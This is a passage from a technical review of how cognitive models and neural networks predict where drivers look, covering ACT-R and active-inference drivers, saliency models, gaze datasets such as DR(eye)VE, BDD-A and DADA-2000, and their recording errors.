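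We can learn little from this comparison about how much conspicuousness matters when the task is also known, because the bottom-up model had no information about what the driver was trying to do. The soft barrier model could choose among only three tasks, two of which involved the objects the researchers were counting.

The KL result also calls for caution, because Johnson and colleagues chose the model's settings by trying many combinations and keeping those that worked for these four driving conditions. They showed that the rule can reproduce the recorded looks with suitable settings, but not that it can predict looks in a fifth condition. They also hoped to run the calculation backwards, to infer a driver's priorities and uncertainties from recorded gaze.

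The program gives the simulated driver the exact distance and angle to the car in front, the speed of its own car and that car's angle to the centre of the lane, rather than an image of the street. The human participants drove among 17 other moving cars, which the researchers left out of the simulation. Adding a pedestrian would require a new module with its own threshold and noise setting.

### A driver built in ACT-R

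The soft barrier model represents looking and steering but few other mental processes. Dario Salvucci took a broader approach with ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought-Rational), an established cognitive architecture. The modeller writes the rules for driving, but ACT-R supplies general theories of abilities such as moving the eyes and judging time, so the modeller cannot assume that the driver does everything at once.

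*Modeling driver behavior in a cognitive architecture* (Salvucci, 2006) simulates driving on a multilane highway. The model combines three processes: controlling the car, monitoring the surroundings and making decisions such as whether to change lanes. Salvucci compared the model's steering, lane position and distribution of gaze with those of human drivers.

Salvucci, Boer and Liu had also used gaze to evaluate an earlier version of the model. *Toward an Integrated Model of Driver Behavior in Cognitive Architecture* compared their simulated driver with people driving on a simulated four-lane highway with traffic. The model predicted aspects of people's eye movements during lane changes. According to the researchers, many of its predictions came from the limits built into ACT-R, without a rule written specifically to produce them.

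ACT-R does not settle every question about timing. Its theory of multitasking describes how two tasks share the mind's resources, but leaves open how long a driver will look at a display before returning to the road. Kujala and Salvucci (2015), in *Modeling visual sampling on in-car displays*, filled this gap with a time limit that the driver keeps adjusting. Their simulated driver searches for a song title on a touch screen while driving:

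1. The driver looks at the screen, starts a mental timer and reads a title chosen at random. The first limit is 17 ticks of the timer, or about half a second.
2. If the title is wrong and time remains, the driver moves to the nearest title not yet read.
3. When the limit has passed, the driver looks back at the road, checking the centre of the lane and then the car in front. The driver also looks back after pressing a button to change the screen.
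4. If the car is stable, the driver adds one tick to the limit and resumes the search. If it is drifting or badly placed, the driver resets the limit to 17 ticks and keeps driving until the car is stable.

The starting value comes from older research by Wierwille, who found that drivers try to keep glances inside the car between 0.5 and 1.6 seconds. The mental timer is designed to be inaccurate in the way human time judgement is. Its ticks become slower and less regular as time passes, so later additions lengthen the limit by more than early ones.

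This predicts that drivers will take longer glances away from the road during longer tasks. Each time the driver looks back and nothing has gone wrong, they become willing to look away for slightly longer next time, and this happens many times during a long search. The limit on glance length therefore keeps rising until something goes wrong, even though the driver never decides to take a risk.

Kujala and Salvucci tested the model against eye-tracking data from two simulator experiments with 12 people each. Participants drove at 80 km/h on a straight, three-lane highway while searching through 60, 90 or 120 song titles. The titles were spread over ten screens in either a list or a grid. As predicted, participants made more glances, and longer ones, when there were more titles. In the first experiment, the longest glances were on average about half a second longer with 12 titles per screen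 than with six.

The model predicted total looking time well, accounting for 84% of the variation between screen designs in the first experiment and 95% in the second, where the researchers had moved the scroll buttons but kept the model's settings the same. It was less accurate about dangerously long glances. Its predicted longest glances were clearly too long in both experiments, and it accounted for only 32% and 42% of the variation in the percentage of glances over two seconds.

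US guidelines recommend testing a display on 24 people. To pass, at least 21 of them must have no more than 15% of their glances away from the road last over two seconds. The model correctly predicted that the six-title list would pass when its scroll buttons were next to the titles. It also predicted a pass with the buttons on the far side, but that version failed. A designer could use the model to choose between screen layouts, but would still have to test a layout on human drivers to find out whether it is safe enough.

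The errors suggest that the rules leave out two things. Real drivers seem to have a maximum glance time, but the model's limit can keep rising on an easy road. Drivers also appear to extend a glance to finish a screen and press the button, whereas the simulated driver tends to look away as soon as time runs out. The assumption that drivers remember which titles they have read was better supported. In a sample of 72 screens, participants rechecked a title on only 7%.

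### Time limits compared with uncertainty

In Kujala and Salvucci's model, the simulated driver looks back because a time limit has expired, and learns only afterwards whether the glance was too long. The model does not estimate uncertainty. In the soft barrier model, the driver looks back because an estimate has become unreliable, even if nothing has gone wrong.

On a straight, empty road, both mechanisms can produce regular glances of similar length. They should differ when the road is about to become harder to drive. A driver who sees a bend ahead can shorten the next glance before the car drifts, but the time-limit model shortens glances only after one has left the car unstable. Kujala and Salvucci expect curves to shorten glances by making the car less stable. This is plausible after a few bends, but it does not explain a shorter glance before the first one. They tested only straight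 roads, so their data cannot show whether drivers shorten their glances before a bend or only after the car becomes unstable.

Jokinen et al. (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, start from the driver's goals. Their simulated driver learns a strategy by reinforcement learning, trying actions and keeping those that earn more reward. A supervisory level estimates the value of attending to each task, taking into account the driver's beliefs about risk, and directs attention accordingly. The model's predictions fit data from people in a driving simulator, both on gaze inside the car and on drift within the lane. The model returns to Sprague and Ballard's idea that drivers look where looking is most valuable, while keeping the human limits that ACT-R modellers emphasise.

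### What an ACT-R driver is given to see

ACT-R includes a theory of how people move their eyes, but it normally does not recognise objects in a camera image. Wiese, Lotz and Russwinkel explain in *SEEV-VM* that the modeller decides which objects exist, where they are and what properties they have. Two modellers can describe the same street differently and get different behaviour from the same driver model.

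Wiese and colleagues propose a new visual module for ACT-R that takes its objects from an outside source, such as a car's own sensors or an image in which every pixel is labelled with the object it belongs to. Another program therefore recognises the objects, but the modeller still sets how salient each one is and marks the areas where the driver expects useful information.

Their module also makes the value term of SEEV change over time. After the driver looks at a car, the relevance of that area falls, then recovers at a rate that depends on how often the modeller expects something to change there. This addresses the problem of the ambulance in Cassavaugh's intersection study, whose rated importance stayed high long after drivers had seen that it was no threat. Wiese and colleagues describe the module as far from finished.

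*CogDriver*, an ACT-R driver, may be an exception to the use of prepared input. Its developers gave it "robotic hands and eyes" so that it could operate a driving simulation directly. It can keep driving for long periods, but this does not show that it looks where people look.

### Looking to gain information

In *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) use a single calculation to choose both how the car moves and where the driver looks. The calculation comes from active inference, a theory in computational neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions it expects to bring preferred observations and reduce its uncertainty. The simulated driver evaluates many possible plans for the next four seconds, favours those with the lowest expected free energy, carries out the first step and plans again.

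For a plan π, the expected free energy G is

G(π) = −E[log P(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Here o is what the driver would observe, s is the actual state of the car and road, and E is the average over everything the driver thinks might happen under the plan. The first average is the plan's pragmatic value, and the second is its epistemic value. Both are subtracted, so the plan with the highest total value has the lowest free energy.

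Pragmatic value measures how well the expected observations match what the driver wants. In the theory, preferences are probabilities, P(o), as if the driver expected to get what they want. In the simulations, the preferred speed follows a bell curve centred on 10 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 1. Pragmatic value is therefore 2 units lower at 8 metres per second than at 10. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would be 8 units lower, so a narrower curve represents a driver who cares more about keeping up speed.

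Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn from an observation. It is the expected KL divergence between the driver's beliefs after the observation, Q(s | o, π), and before it, Q(s | π). A look that could not change these beliefs has no epistemic value. For example, a look in complete darkness has none, however uncertain the driver is, because the view would be the same whatever was out there.

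Both values are in the same units, so the driver can weigh one against the other. In the soft barrier model, a rule combines separate settings for uncertainty and priority. In active inference, how much uncertainty matters also depends on what could happen next, such as the car leaving the lane.

### From the phone back to the road

In one set of simulations, the driver uses a phone on a straight, empty road. The modellers represent the wish to use the phone as a strong preference for looking away. The preferred probability of looking at the road is about 1 in 1,100 (a natural logarithm of −7), and that of looking away is nearly 1 (a logarithm close to 0).

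Just after looking at the road, the driver knows where the car is in the lane. Looking again would provide almost no new information and would interrupt the phone task, so looking at the phone has the higher total value.

While the driver looks down, small random disturbances affect the steering. The program represents the driver's belief about the car's position as a cloud of possible positions, which spreads across the lane. The phone is still as satisfying, but a look at the road would now reveal more about the car's position, so the epistemic value of looking up rises. At first, the spread hardly affects the pragmatic value of either choice, but both values begin to fall once some of the possible positions lie near or beyond the lane edge.

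Eventually the information from a look at the road outweighs the preference for the phone, and the driver looks up. The cloud shrinks at once, the epistemic value of looking at the road falls, and the driver returns to the phone. When Engström and colleagues strengthened the wish to look away by changing its value from −7 to −10, the driver tolerated a wider cloud before looking up.

The modeller chooses the number −7, which largely determines how long the driver is willing to look away, much like the personal limit in Senders's theory. The newer model also describes how that willingness interacts with speed, steering and road width.

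Using the phone made the simulated driver slow down, wander more within the lane and make more large steering corrections. The slowing follows from the calculation, because a slower car takes longer to reach the edge of the lane, which leaves more time for the phone. When the researchers made the speed preference very strict, the driver could no longer gain time by slowing down and took shorter glances at the phone.

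Narrowing the lane from 3 to 2.5 metres made the driver slow down and take shorter, more frequent glances at the phone. With less room for error, looking at the road became worthwhile at a lower level of uncertainty. The direction of this effect agrees with experiments in which drivers accepted less time without seeing the road in narrower lanes.

### The pedestrian behind the bus

In the other scenario, a car approaches a large parked vehicle, such as a bus, that might hide a pedestrian. The simulated driver starts at 10 metres per second and believes there is a 20% chance that someone is there. The driver slows down, reaches a point with a clear view, sees nobody and speeds up again.

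When Engström and colleagues also let the car move sideways, the simulated driver steered left to see past the obstacle sooner. This resolved the driver's uncertainty after about two seconds instead of three, so the car could speed up earlier. Moving left was less comfortable than staying in the centre of the lane, but the information made it worthwhile. The eyes do not move separately in this simulation, so moving the whole car serves the same purpose as a glance.

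If the driver started out certain that nobody was there, the car did not slow down or move left. A driver who is certain expects to learn nothing by checking, even if the belief is wrong. Engström and colleagues suggest that this could describe a novice who has not learned how often pedestrians appear, or an overconfident drunk driver. It might also describe the drivers in Strelau and Deml's experiment, who rarely rated a junction as ambiguous, but nobody has fitted the model to them.

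### Matching patterns is not fitting gaze

Engström and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand instead of fitting them to recorded gaze. They ran each phone condition ten times and checked whether speed, steering and glances changed in the same direction as in earlier studies of human drivers. This is weaker evidence than Johnson's comparison of look durations or Kujala and Salvucci's comparison of glances. It shows that one principle can produce several familiar patterns, but another set of preferences might produce them too. They did not compare the pedestrian simulation with recorded drives either, so its realism can be judged only by how plausible the manoeuvre seems.

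Some details are unrealistic. The simulated driver absorbs everything instantly, so a look at the road usually lasts one time step of 200 milliseconds. The driver also has no peripheral vision while using the phone. To make the risk of leaving the lane count during glances at the phone, the researchers assumed that the driver could always sense crossing the lane edge, as if from a rumble strip. They call this "somewhat arbitrary".

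The simulations also give the driver much of the information that a real driver would have to work out. In the phone simulations, a look at the road gives the car's exact position and heading, and the driver already knows how large the steering disturbances are. In the pedestrian simulation, only one person could be hidden, at one known place, and that person would always step into the road. The program calculates from the geometry when that place comes into view, so the simulated driver doesn't have to recognise a bus or realise that someone might be behind it.

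*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach beyond these demonstrations to drivers who have to detect a threat quickly and choose how to avoid it. Engström and colleagues had also proposed learning the parameters from data and replacing the hand-built model of how traffic moves with a neural network that predicts what other road users will do.

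## How does a neural network learn where drivers look?

The cognitive models discussed so far need someone to describe the street first, including its objects and how much they matter to the driver. A neural network instead starts from the pixels of a road video. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's predicted gaze map with a map of recorded gaze and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. What the network learns therefore depends on the recordings. Researchers call the recorded maps "ground truth", but making them involves compromises, and one widely used dataset contained many errors.

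### Conspicuity without learning

Researchers computed attention maps from pixels long before they trained networks to do it. In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*, Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) designed every step of their bottom-up model by hand. Their model remains a standard point of comparison, for example in *Semantic Saliency from Multi-Modal Large Language Model Scene Understanding Maps* (2026).

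The program takes a colour photograph and produces versions of it at nine scales, each half as wide and half as high as the one before. A pixel in a small version summarises a large patch of the photograph. Subtracting a coarse version from a finer one therefore measures how much a spot differs from its surroundings, which vision scientists call centre-surround contrast. For brightness, the calculation is

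contrast(c, s) = |I(c) ⊖ I(s)|

where I(c) is the finer version and I(s) the coarser one. The symbol ⊖ means that the program enlarges the coarser version to match the finer one and subtracts pixel by pixel. The middle of a blank wall gives almost zero, and a lit screen on a dark building gives a high value.

Six pairs of scales give six brightness maps. The same procedure gives 12 colour maps (red against green and blue against yellow) and 24 maps of edges in four orientations, for a total of 42 feature maps.

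If the program simply added these maps, an object that stood out in only a few of them could disappear among the rest. It therefore rescales every map to the same maximum, M, and multiplies each map by (M − m)², where m is the average height of its other peaks. Suppose M is 10. A map whose other peaks average 2 is multiplied by 64, but one whose other peaks average 9 is multiplied by 1. The program then adds up the maps for each type of feature, applies the same weighting (N) to the three totals and averages them:

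saliency = ⅓ [N(brightness) + N(colour) + N(orientation)]

In a photograph of the junction, the billboard is large, bright, colourful and unlike anything around it, so it produces one dominant peak in several brightness and colour maps, and those maps get large multipliers. The motorcycle is small and dark. Its edges appear in the orientation maps, but so do the edges of signposts, kerbs and window frames, so those maps get small multipliers. The highest point in the final map is therefore on the billboard. Itti and colleagues report a similar result for a real photograph, in which the model first selected an orange telephone box because of its colour. The billboard's moving pictures would make no difference, because the 1998 model has no motion channel.

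After selecting a location, the model suppresses it for roughly 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time and selects the next most salient one. It might eventually select the motorcycle, but it would select the same places in the same order if the driver were parked.

Itti and colleagues found that the model quickly picked out traffic signs and that most of the places it selected in photographs were objects of interest, such as people and vehicles. They did not compare its choices with recorded eye movements. Palazzi, Abati and colleagues (2017) tested two later bottom-up video models in *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention*. Neither had learned from gaze recordings, and both matched drivers' gaze poorly. The models' maps had correlations of 0.04 and 0.11 with drivers' gaze, where 1 would be a perfect match. A single map of average gaze, used for every frame, reached 0.51.

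### From video frames to a gaze map

A neural network also computes feature maps and combines them into one map. The difference is that training determines the filters and how much each one counts. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The network receives a video frame, or a short run of frames, as grids of numbers.
2. Small filters slide across the grids. At each position, a filter multiplies the nearby values by its weights and adds the results, which produces a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the earlier feature maps, so they can respond to a wheel or a pedestrian as well as to edges.
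3. The last layers combine the feature maps into one gaze map, which many networks rescale so that its values add up to 1.
4. The program measures the error between this map and the recorded one.
5. For each weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. It changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with other frames.

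The error is often the KL divergence. If Y is the recorded map and Ŷ the prediction, it is

KL = Σ Y log(Y / Ŷ)

summed over all the pixels. Here is an invented example with only three places to look:

| Place | Recorded gaze | Early prediction | Later prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Billboard | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The early prediction resembles the output of a conspicuity model and has an error of 0.60. In the later prediction, some of the probability has moved from the billboard to the motorcycle, and the error is 0.17. The weights changed because the people in the recordings looked at the motorcycle, not because anyone programmed in a rule that motorcycles matter more than billboards.

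Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations*, updated their network's weights 10,000 times, using ten sequences of six frames each time. They had about 30,000 training frames, so with equal sampling each frame would be used about 20 times. Because 30,000 frames is a small dataset for learning to recognise everything on a street, they took their first layers from AlexNet, a network already trained to classify photographs. They kept those layers' weights fixed and trained only the later layers on gaze data.

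### Motion and memory

A single frame does not show whether a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb or back onto it. Palazzi and colleagues therefore gave their network 16 consecutive frames, about 0.65 seconds of video, and used filters that extend across time as well as space.

The network has three branches with the same design. One receives the colour video, another receives the direction and speed of movement at each point in the image, and the third receives another program's estimate of what each pixel belongs to, such as road, vehicle or person. Each branch produces its own gaze map, and the network adds the three together.

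Palazzi and colleagues tested the branches separately and in combination. The colour branch alone had a KL divergence of 1.415. Adding motion reduced it to 1.399, and adding the object labels as well reduced it only to 1.398. They concluded that a system short of time or computing power could do without the labels. The motion branch may add so little because the colour branch receives 16 frames and can already pick up some motion.

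Xia and colleagues instead gave their network a form of memory. It extracts features from each frame and passes them to a convolutional LSTM, a layer that carries information from one frame to the next while keeping track of its position in the image. They sampled the video three times a second, so a six-frame training sequence covered about two seconds. The network outputs a coarse grid of 64 by 36 cells, each with a probability that people look there.

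### The pull of the centre

Drivers mostly look at the road ahead, and their gaze narrows towards the road's vanishing point as they go faster. A network can therefore score quite well by highlighting the middle of every frame. In Palazzi and colleagues' tests, a fixed map of average gaze had a KL divergence of 1.60 from recorded gaze, compared with 1.40 for the full network (lower is better). A competing network with memory had learned little more than the average, since its predictions diverged from the fixed map by only 0.11.

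Palazzi and colleagues countered this by also training each branch on randomly placed crops that covered less than a quarter of the image. The place where the driver looked could be anywhere in a crop, so the network had to use what was visible there. This should help when drivers look away from the centre for a reason, such as a turn or an overtaking manoeuvre. On those frames, the network's error was 1.80 and the fixed map's was 2.35, a much larger gap than on the test drives as a whole.

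Xia and colleagues trained their network more often on frames with unusual gaze, because a driver who looks away from the usual place has probably seen something important. For each frame, they measured the KL divergence between its gaze map and the average map for the whole clip. Frames close to the average appeared rarely in training, and the frequency rose with the divergence, up to a limit.

This produced only a small gain. The error fell from 1.71 to 1.67 on the most unusual test frames, a change within measurement uncertainty, and stayed at 1.24 on the whole test set. The trained network did more than detect people, however. Human viewers had attended to 33% of the pedestrians that an object detector found in the videos, but to 48% of those that the network highlighted.

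Unusual gaze is also an imperfect sign of importance. A glance at a shop window or an eye-tracking error can differ from the average as much as a glance at a child running into the road. Kotseruba and Tsotsos tried similar weighting with their own network, SCOUT. Overall error fell by about 6%, but they found that heavily weighted frames did not always coincide with a driver's action, and they warn that the method may amplify noise.

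### A smaller network, and the value of scene meaning

These networks have become much smaller. *SalM2* (Zhao, Mu and colleagues, 2025) predicts a gaze map from a single frame using about 80,000 trainable weights, whereas the largest network in the paper's comparison has 87 million. Its image branch uses Mamba, a type of layer that processes features in sequence while keeping a compact summary of the earlier ones. The training error is calculated for each pixel as a separate yes-or-no prediction, rather than by comparing whole distributions.

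On BDD-A, the dataset that Xia and colleagues collected, the small network's correlation with recorded gaze was 0.64. None of the seven other networks did better, and the weakest reached 0.55. By KL divergence, the best of the others did slightly better than the small network, scoring 1.04 against 1.08. If a network can be a thousand times larger without predicting gaze noticeably better, size probably doesn't limit accuracy. The recordings may limit it, since a map made from a handful of viewers is only a rough estimate of where people look.

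A second branch is meant to supply the meaning of the scene. It uses CLIP, a large network trained to match images with text, to describe the frame as a list of numbers, which it passes to the image branch. The count of 80,000 weights leaves out CLIP because Zhao and colleagues did not train it, but a car using the full model would still have to run CLIP.

The second branch might not be necessary, though. Without it, the correlation on BDD-A was 0.63 instead of 0.64, and the KL divergence was 1.09 instead of 1.08. On a dataset of driving in rain, three of the six scores were slightly better without it. Zhao and colleagues show sequences in which the branch shifts predicted gaze towards a crossing car or a waiting pedestrian, but such cases hardly affect the averages.

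In *DADA*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2019) found a similar result with videos of accidents. Their network processes the video along one path and object labels along another. Adding the labels late reduced the KL divergence from 2.98 to 2.89, while adding them early raised it to 3.31. The researchers suspect that the labelling program makes mistakes in heavy rain and poor light.

Three teams gave their networks extra information about what was in the scene, but none of the networks improved much. This may be partly because the extra information comes from the same images that the main branch already processes. Zhao and colleagues call their CLIP branch "top-down", but the images it processes don't show whether the driver is about to turn left.

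### How researchers make the target

All these scores measure agreement with a recorded gaze map, which researchers have to construct. The DR(eye)VE dataset comes from eight people, seven of them men, driving in real traffic. Palazzi and colleagues recorded 74 five-minute drives in towns, in the countryside and on motorways, totalling about 555,000 frames. The drivers wore glasses that tracked their eyes 60 times a second and filmed the view in front of them. A second camera on the roof filmed a steadier, wider view of the road.

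The network needs the position of the driver's gaze in the roof camera's picture. A program therefore matched visual details between the two videos and calculated a geometric transformation, called a homography, that maps each gaze point onto that picture.

Gaze was measured 60 times a second and the video ran at 25 frames a second, so each frame has only two or three gaze points, all from one person. Palazzi and colleagues therefore combined the gaze from 25 frames, or one second, into each map. This keeps short glances, such as two quick looks at traffic lights in one of their examples, but loses their order. The one-second window is centred on the frame, so the target also includes gaze from up to half a second after it.

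They also had people inspect the frames in which gaze strayed far from its usual place. The inspectors classed these deviations as looks that served a manoeuvre, tracking errors, looks that depended on the driver's personal experience, or inattention, such as looking at an advertisement. A driver who glanced at the billboard at the junction would therefore count as inattentive, although the glance would remain in the gaze data.

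BDD-A and DADA-2000, the dataset of Fang and colleagues, use recordings of people watching videos in a laboratory:

| | DR(eye)VE | BDD-A | DADA-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose gaze was recorded | 8 | 45 | 20 |
| What they did | Drove | Watched as a driving instructor | Watched and imagined driving |
| Videos | 74 drives | 1,232 clips around braking | 2,000 clips of accidents |
| Length | 6 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.1 hours |
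| People per moment of video | 1 | At least 4 | At least 5 |

For the BDD-A dataset, participants watched driving videos while imagining that they sat beside a student driver, and pressed a key whenever they would have warned or corrected the student. Xia and colleagues then averaged the gaze of the several people who watched each moment into one map. The map can show attention to both a motorcycle and a pedestrian, and one viewer's glance at a tree has little effect on it.

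For DADA-2000, Fang and colleagues collected accident videos from public datasets and video websites. They wanted to know exactly when viewers noticed the object involved in the crash, so they did not pool gaze over time. Viewers were slowest when the filming car hit a motorbike. On average, their gaze reached the motorbike 13 frames, or a little under half a second, after half of it had come into view. Drivers might well be slower, because the volunteers watched 40 clips in a row, mostly of the same type of accident, and so had good reason to expect the next one.

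### Correcting DR(eye)VE

Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined the raw recordings behind DR(eye)VE and found that many of its gaze maps were wrong. The two cameras often had not started or stopped together, and the videos had no timestamps. The videos were out of step by seven frames on average, and by more than a second in a tenth of them. In one example, a car appeared on the driver's left in one video and on the right in the supposedly matching frame of the other. A network trained on such frames would learn to associate the driver's gaze with a scene the driver had not yet seen or had already passed. Kotseruba and Tsotsos realigned the videos by hand, using events visible in both, such as a traffic light changing or a wiper moving.

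The original maps also counted saccades and blinks as looking, although people see very little during either. When a driver glanced down at the speedometer, the glance left a trail of gaze points down the pooled map. Kotseruba and Tsotsos therefore kept only fixations.

Nearly 3% of fixations were on things inside the car, such as the speedometer, mirrors and passengers. The original processing had projected these onto the road scene, so a look at the rear-view mirror could be recorded as a look at whatever was behind it in the picture. Kotseruba and Tsotsos labelled these fixations by hand and removed the ones unrelated to the road scene.

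Glances outside the roof camera's view were harder to correct. Drivers look through a side window or over a shoulder at almost every intersection. The original dataset either placed these glances at random points in the scene or left the map blank. The corrected version moves them to the nearest edge of the picture, which preserves their direction and height. For a driver checking the road to the left, this is much better than a random point, but it cannot show what the driver saw. For example, a network can learn to highlight the left edge at intersections without ever receiving an image of a motorcycle approaching from that side.

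Kotseruba and Tsotsos also combined gaze from neighbouring frames differently. They tracked each fixated point through the video instead of applying one geometric transformation to the whole frame.

With the new maps, every network Kotseruba and Tsotsos tested improved on three of four measures. For example, the KL divergence of Xia and colleagues' network fell from 2.55 to 1.61 after retraining. A version never trained on DR(eye)VE also improved, from 3.15 to 2.07, so much of the gain comes from targets that are easier to match. In Kotseruba and Tsotsos's results, every network did worse on the fourth measure, which scores a prediction at the exact points people fixated, although they say that all measures improved.

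They also found a fault in the DR(eye)VE code for calculating KL divergence. Two identical maps should have a divergence of 0, but with some settings the code returned negative numbers. With a more reliable program, the DR(eye)VE network's error on the original maps was 2.63 instead of 1.59. The ranking of the three networks they checked stayed the same, but KL scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same code and the same version of the data.

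DR(eye)VE's problems are probably common. In *Investigating and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze*, Kotseruba (2024) analysed the four largest public datasets that combine driving video with eye tracking, and found that the usual ways of recording and processing them produced noisy, missing or inaccurate data, particularly at intersections. Only DR(eye)VE could be corrected in this way, because raw recordings weren't available for the others.

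### Watching a road and driving on it

Xia and colleagues showed 200 ten-second clips from DR(eye)VE to people in a laboratory and compared their gaze with that of the original drivers on the road. The laboratory gaze maps highlighted a larger share of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the clips than the drivers' maps did. In an online test, 32 people watched clips with each map laid over the video and chose the map closer to where a good driver would look. They chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials.

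This is good evidence that laboratory maps cover more of what matters in a scene. But several viewers together will look at more objects than one driver can. The comparison also used the DR(eye)VE maps before Kotseruba and Tsotsos corrected them, so the judges may sometimes have rejected an alignment error instead of the driver's real gaze. The judges were also assessing where a good driver would look rather than where drivers do look. Xia and colleagues themselves say the result does not make laboratory maps better in general.

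The main objection to laboratory viewing is that the viewers aren't driving. They don't have to stay in their lane or check a mirror before changing lanes, and looking away has no consequences. Palazzi and colleagues argue that this lighter mental load changes how people pay attention, and that factors such as distance to the monitor can also affect their gaze.

Viewers also cannot look beyond the edge of the video, whereas a driver turning left at the junction may have to turn their head to see far enough up the road. Laboratory data therefore has no glances outside the camera's view to correct. Kotseruba also documents differences between on-road and laboratory gaze at intersections.

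Researchers usually have to study rare dangers in the laboratory, though. DR(eye)VE has on average one pedestrian in every 25 frames, compared with one in every four for BDD-A, and researchers can't stage 2,000 real accidents to record drivers' gaze. Laboratory and on-road gaze also seem fairly similar on ordinary roads. After some extra training on laboratory gaze for DR(eye)VE clips, Xia and colleagues' network predicted the drivers' gaze about as well as Palazzi and colleagues' network did. Most of that driving was routine, so the result is little evidence of what drivers do at junctions. On-road recordings are better evidence of that, even with glances moved to the edge of the picture.

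Neither method guarantees that people looked at the right things. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, shows an example from BDD-A in which the gaze map does not cover an oncoming vehicle that deserved attention. It warns that recorded gaze may be inadequate for training safety-critical models. If everyone who watched a clip missed a motorcycle, a network that highlighted it would score worse than one that did not.

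## What changes when a network is given the task or language?

A driver waiting to turn left looks at different places from one waiting to drive straight on. The video can look the same in both cases until the car moves, so a network that receives only video can only predict something like an average of the two gaze patterns. Combined models add information that the video lacks, such as the planned manoeuvre, the road layout or a description in words.

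A network can be given a fact, such as "left turn in 20 metres", and learn where drivers usually look in that situation. It can also be given a cognitive mechanism, which is a rule for how drivers direct their gaze, for example that uncertainty grows while the driver looks elsewhere. Either can improve a model's score, but adding a fact does not explain why drivers look where they do.

### Adding the next manoeuvre

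*SCOUT+* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2024) describes an early method that hardly changes the network. In 2017, Tawari and Kang sorted driving video by how fast the car was turning and averaged the recorded gaze maps in each group. They then multiplied the network's prediction by the average map for the current rate of turn. This improved some measures by about 5%, but it can help only once the car has begun to turn, and drivers check a junction before turning.

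SCOUT, the network that Kotseruba and Tsotsos built alongside their corrected version of DR(eye)VE, takes 16 video frames as input, or about half a second. The best version also receives the next manoeuvre (left, right or straight on), the distance to the next junction, and whether the driver has right of way or must yield.

The dataset does not record when drivers learned of each turn. Kotseruba and Tsotsos therefore borrowed a formula from design guidelines for spoken navigation instructions:

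lead distance in metres = 2.22 × speed in km/h + 37

At 50 km/h this gives 148 metres. If the junction is further away, the network receives a value meaning "too far" instead of the distance.

The network combines the facts with the video by cross-attention:

1. One part of the network turns the video into lists of numbers, each describing the features of one part of the scene. Another part turns the facts into a list of numbers called a query.
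2. The program scores how well the query matches the features of each part of the scene and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It averages the visual features using these weights, adds the query and passes the result to the layers that draw the gaze map.

Step 2 converts match scores to weights with the same exponential formula that the soft barrier model uses to choose a task. For example, if the query for "left turn, must yield" has match scores of 2 for the road to the left, 1 for the road ahead and 0 for the pavement, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. These scores are invented, but in the real network they come from training, so no modeller has to write a rule that drivers look left before turning.

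Kotseruba and Tsotsos trained several versions on the corrected data. The table shows their KL divergence from recorded gaze, where lower is better:

| Version of SCOUT | All frames | Yielding at a junction without lights | Right of way at a roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 1.08 | 3.11 | 1.26 |
| Video only, errors on unusual frames count more | 1.01 | 2.74 | 1.41 |
| Video only, unusual frames appear more often | 1.01 | 2.62 | 1.51 |
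| Video plus current speed, acceleration and manoeuvre | 0.97 | 2.42 | 1.29 |
| Video plus next manoeuvre, distance and right of way | 0.92 | 2.09 | 1.43 |

The three facts helped most at junctions where the driver had to yield. Junctions without lights make up less than 4% of the frames, so even a large improvement there hardly changes the overall figure.

However, giving unusual frames more weight, with no information about the task, achieved almost half of the overall improvement from 1.08 to 0.92, so not all of that gain should be credited to knowledge of the task. Kotseruba and Tsotsos did not test the weighting and the task information together, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

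Predictions got worse at roundabouts where the driver had right of way. Kotseruba and Tsotsos explain that the network learned to highlight the edges of the road near any junction, even when the driver had priority and looked ahead. They also mention a decline on highways, but their results for the best version show an improvement there. Their explanation for roundabouts seems incomplete, because both video-only versions with extra weighting also did worse there. Perhaps anything that pushes predictions away from the centre reduces accuracy where drivers keep looking ahead. Roundabouts account for under 1% of the frames, so the decline could also be noise.

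The labels may also contain information about the driver's gaze. At junctions where the driver yielded, Kotseruba and Tsotsos counted the junction as starting when the driver first fixated the intersecting road. If the right-of-way label given to the network starts at the same frame, it reveals that the driver has just looked to the side. Part of the drop from 3.11 to 2.09 would then come from the gaze that the network is supposed to predict. Starting the label at a fixed distance from the junction would show whether this happens.

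SCOUT adds facts to the network's input, but it has no mechanism for determining when a driver needs to look again. The network receives half a second of video and no record of earlier glances. If the car is standing still and nothing in view changes, SCOUT predicts the same map whether the driver last looked left one second ago or ten.

### A street map instead of labels

People labelled the turns and junctions in DR(eye)VE by hand, which isn't possible while a car is driving in traffic. SCOUT+ replaces these labels with a map made from GPS data. A program matches the car's positions to a street network from OpenStreetMap, cuts out the area within about 100 metres of the car and rotates it so that the direction of travel points up. A small neural network turns this image into the query for cross-attention.

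With the map, the KL divergence on DR(eye)VE was 0.94, close to the 0.92 that SCOUT achieved with hand-made labels. When drivers yielded at junctions without lights, the divergence was 2.56, about halfway between the results for video alone and for video with labels. The remaining gap between the map and the labels may exist because the map doesn't include the driver's next manoeuvre or right of way. The gap is also consistent with the hand-made labels partly revealing where drivers looked, since the map contains nothing derived from their gaze.

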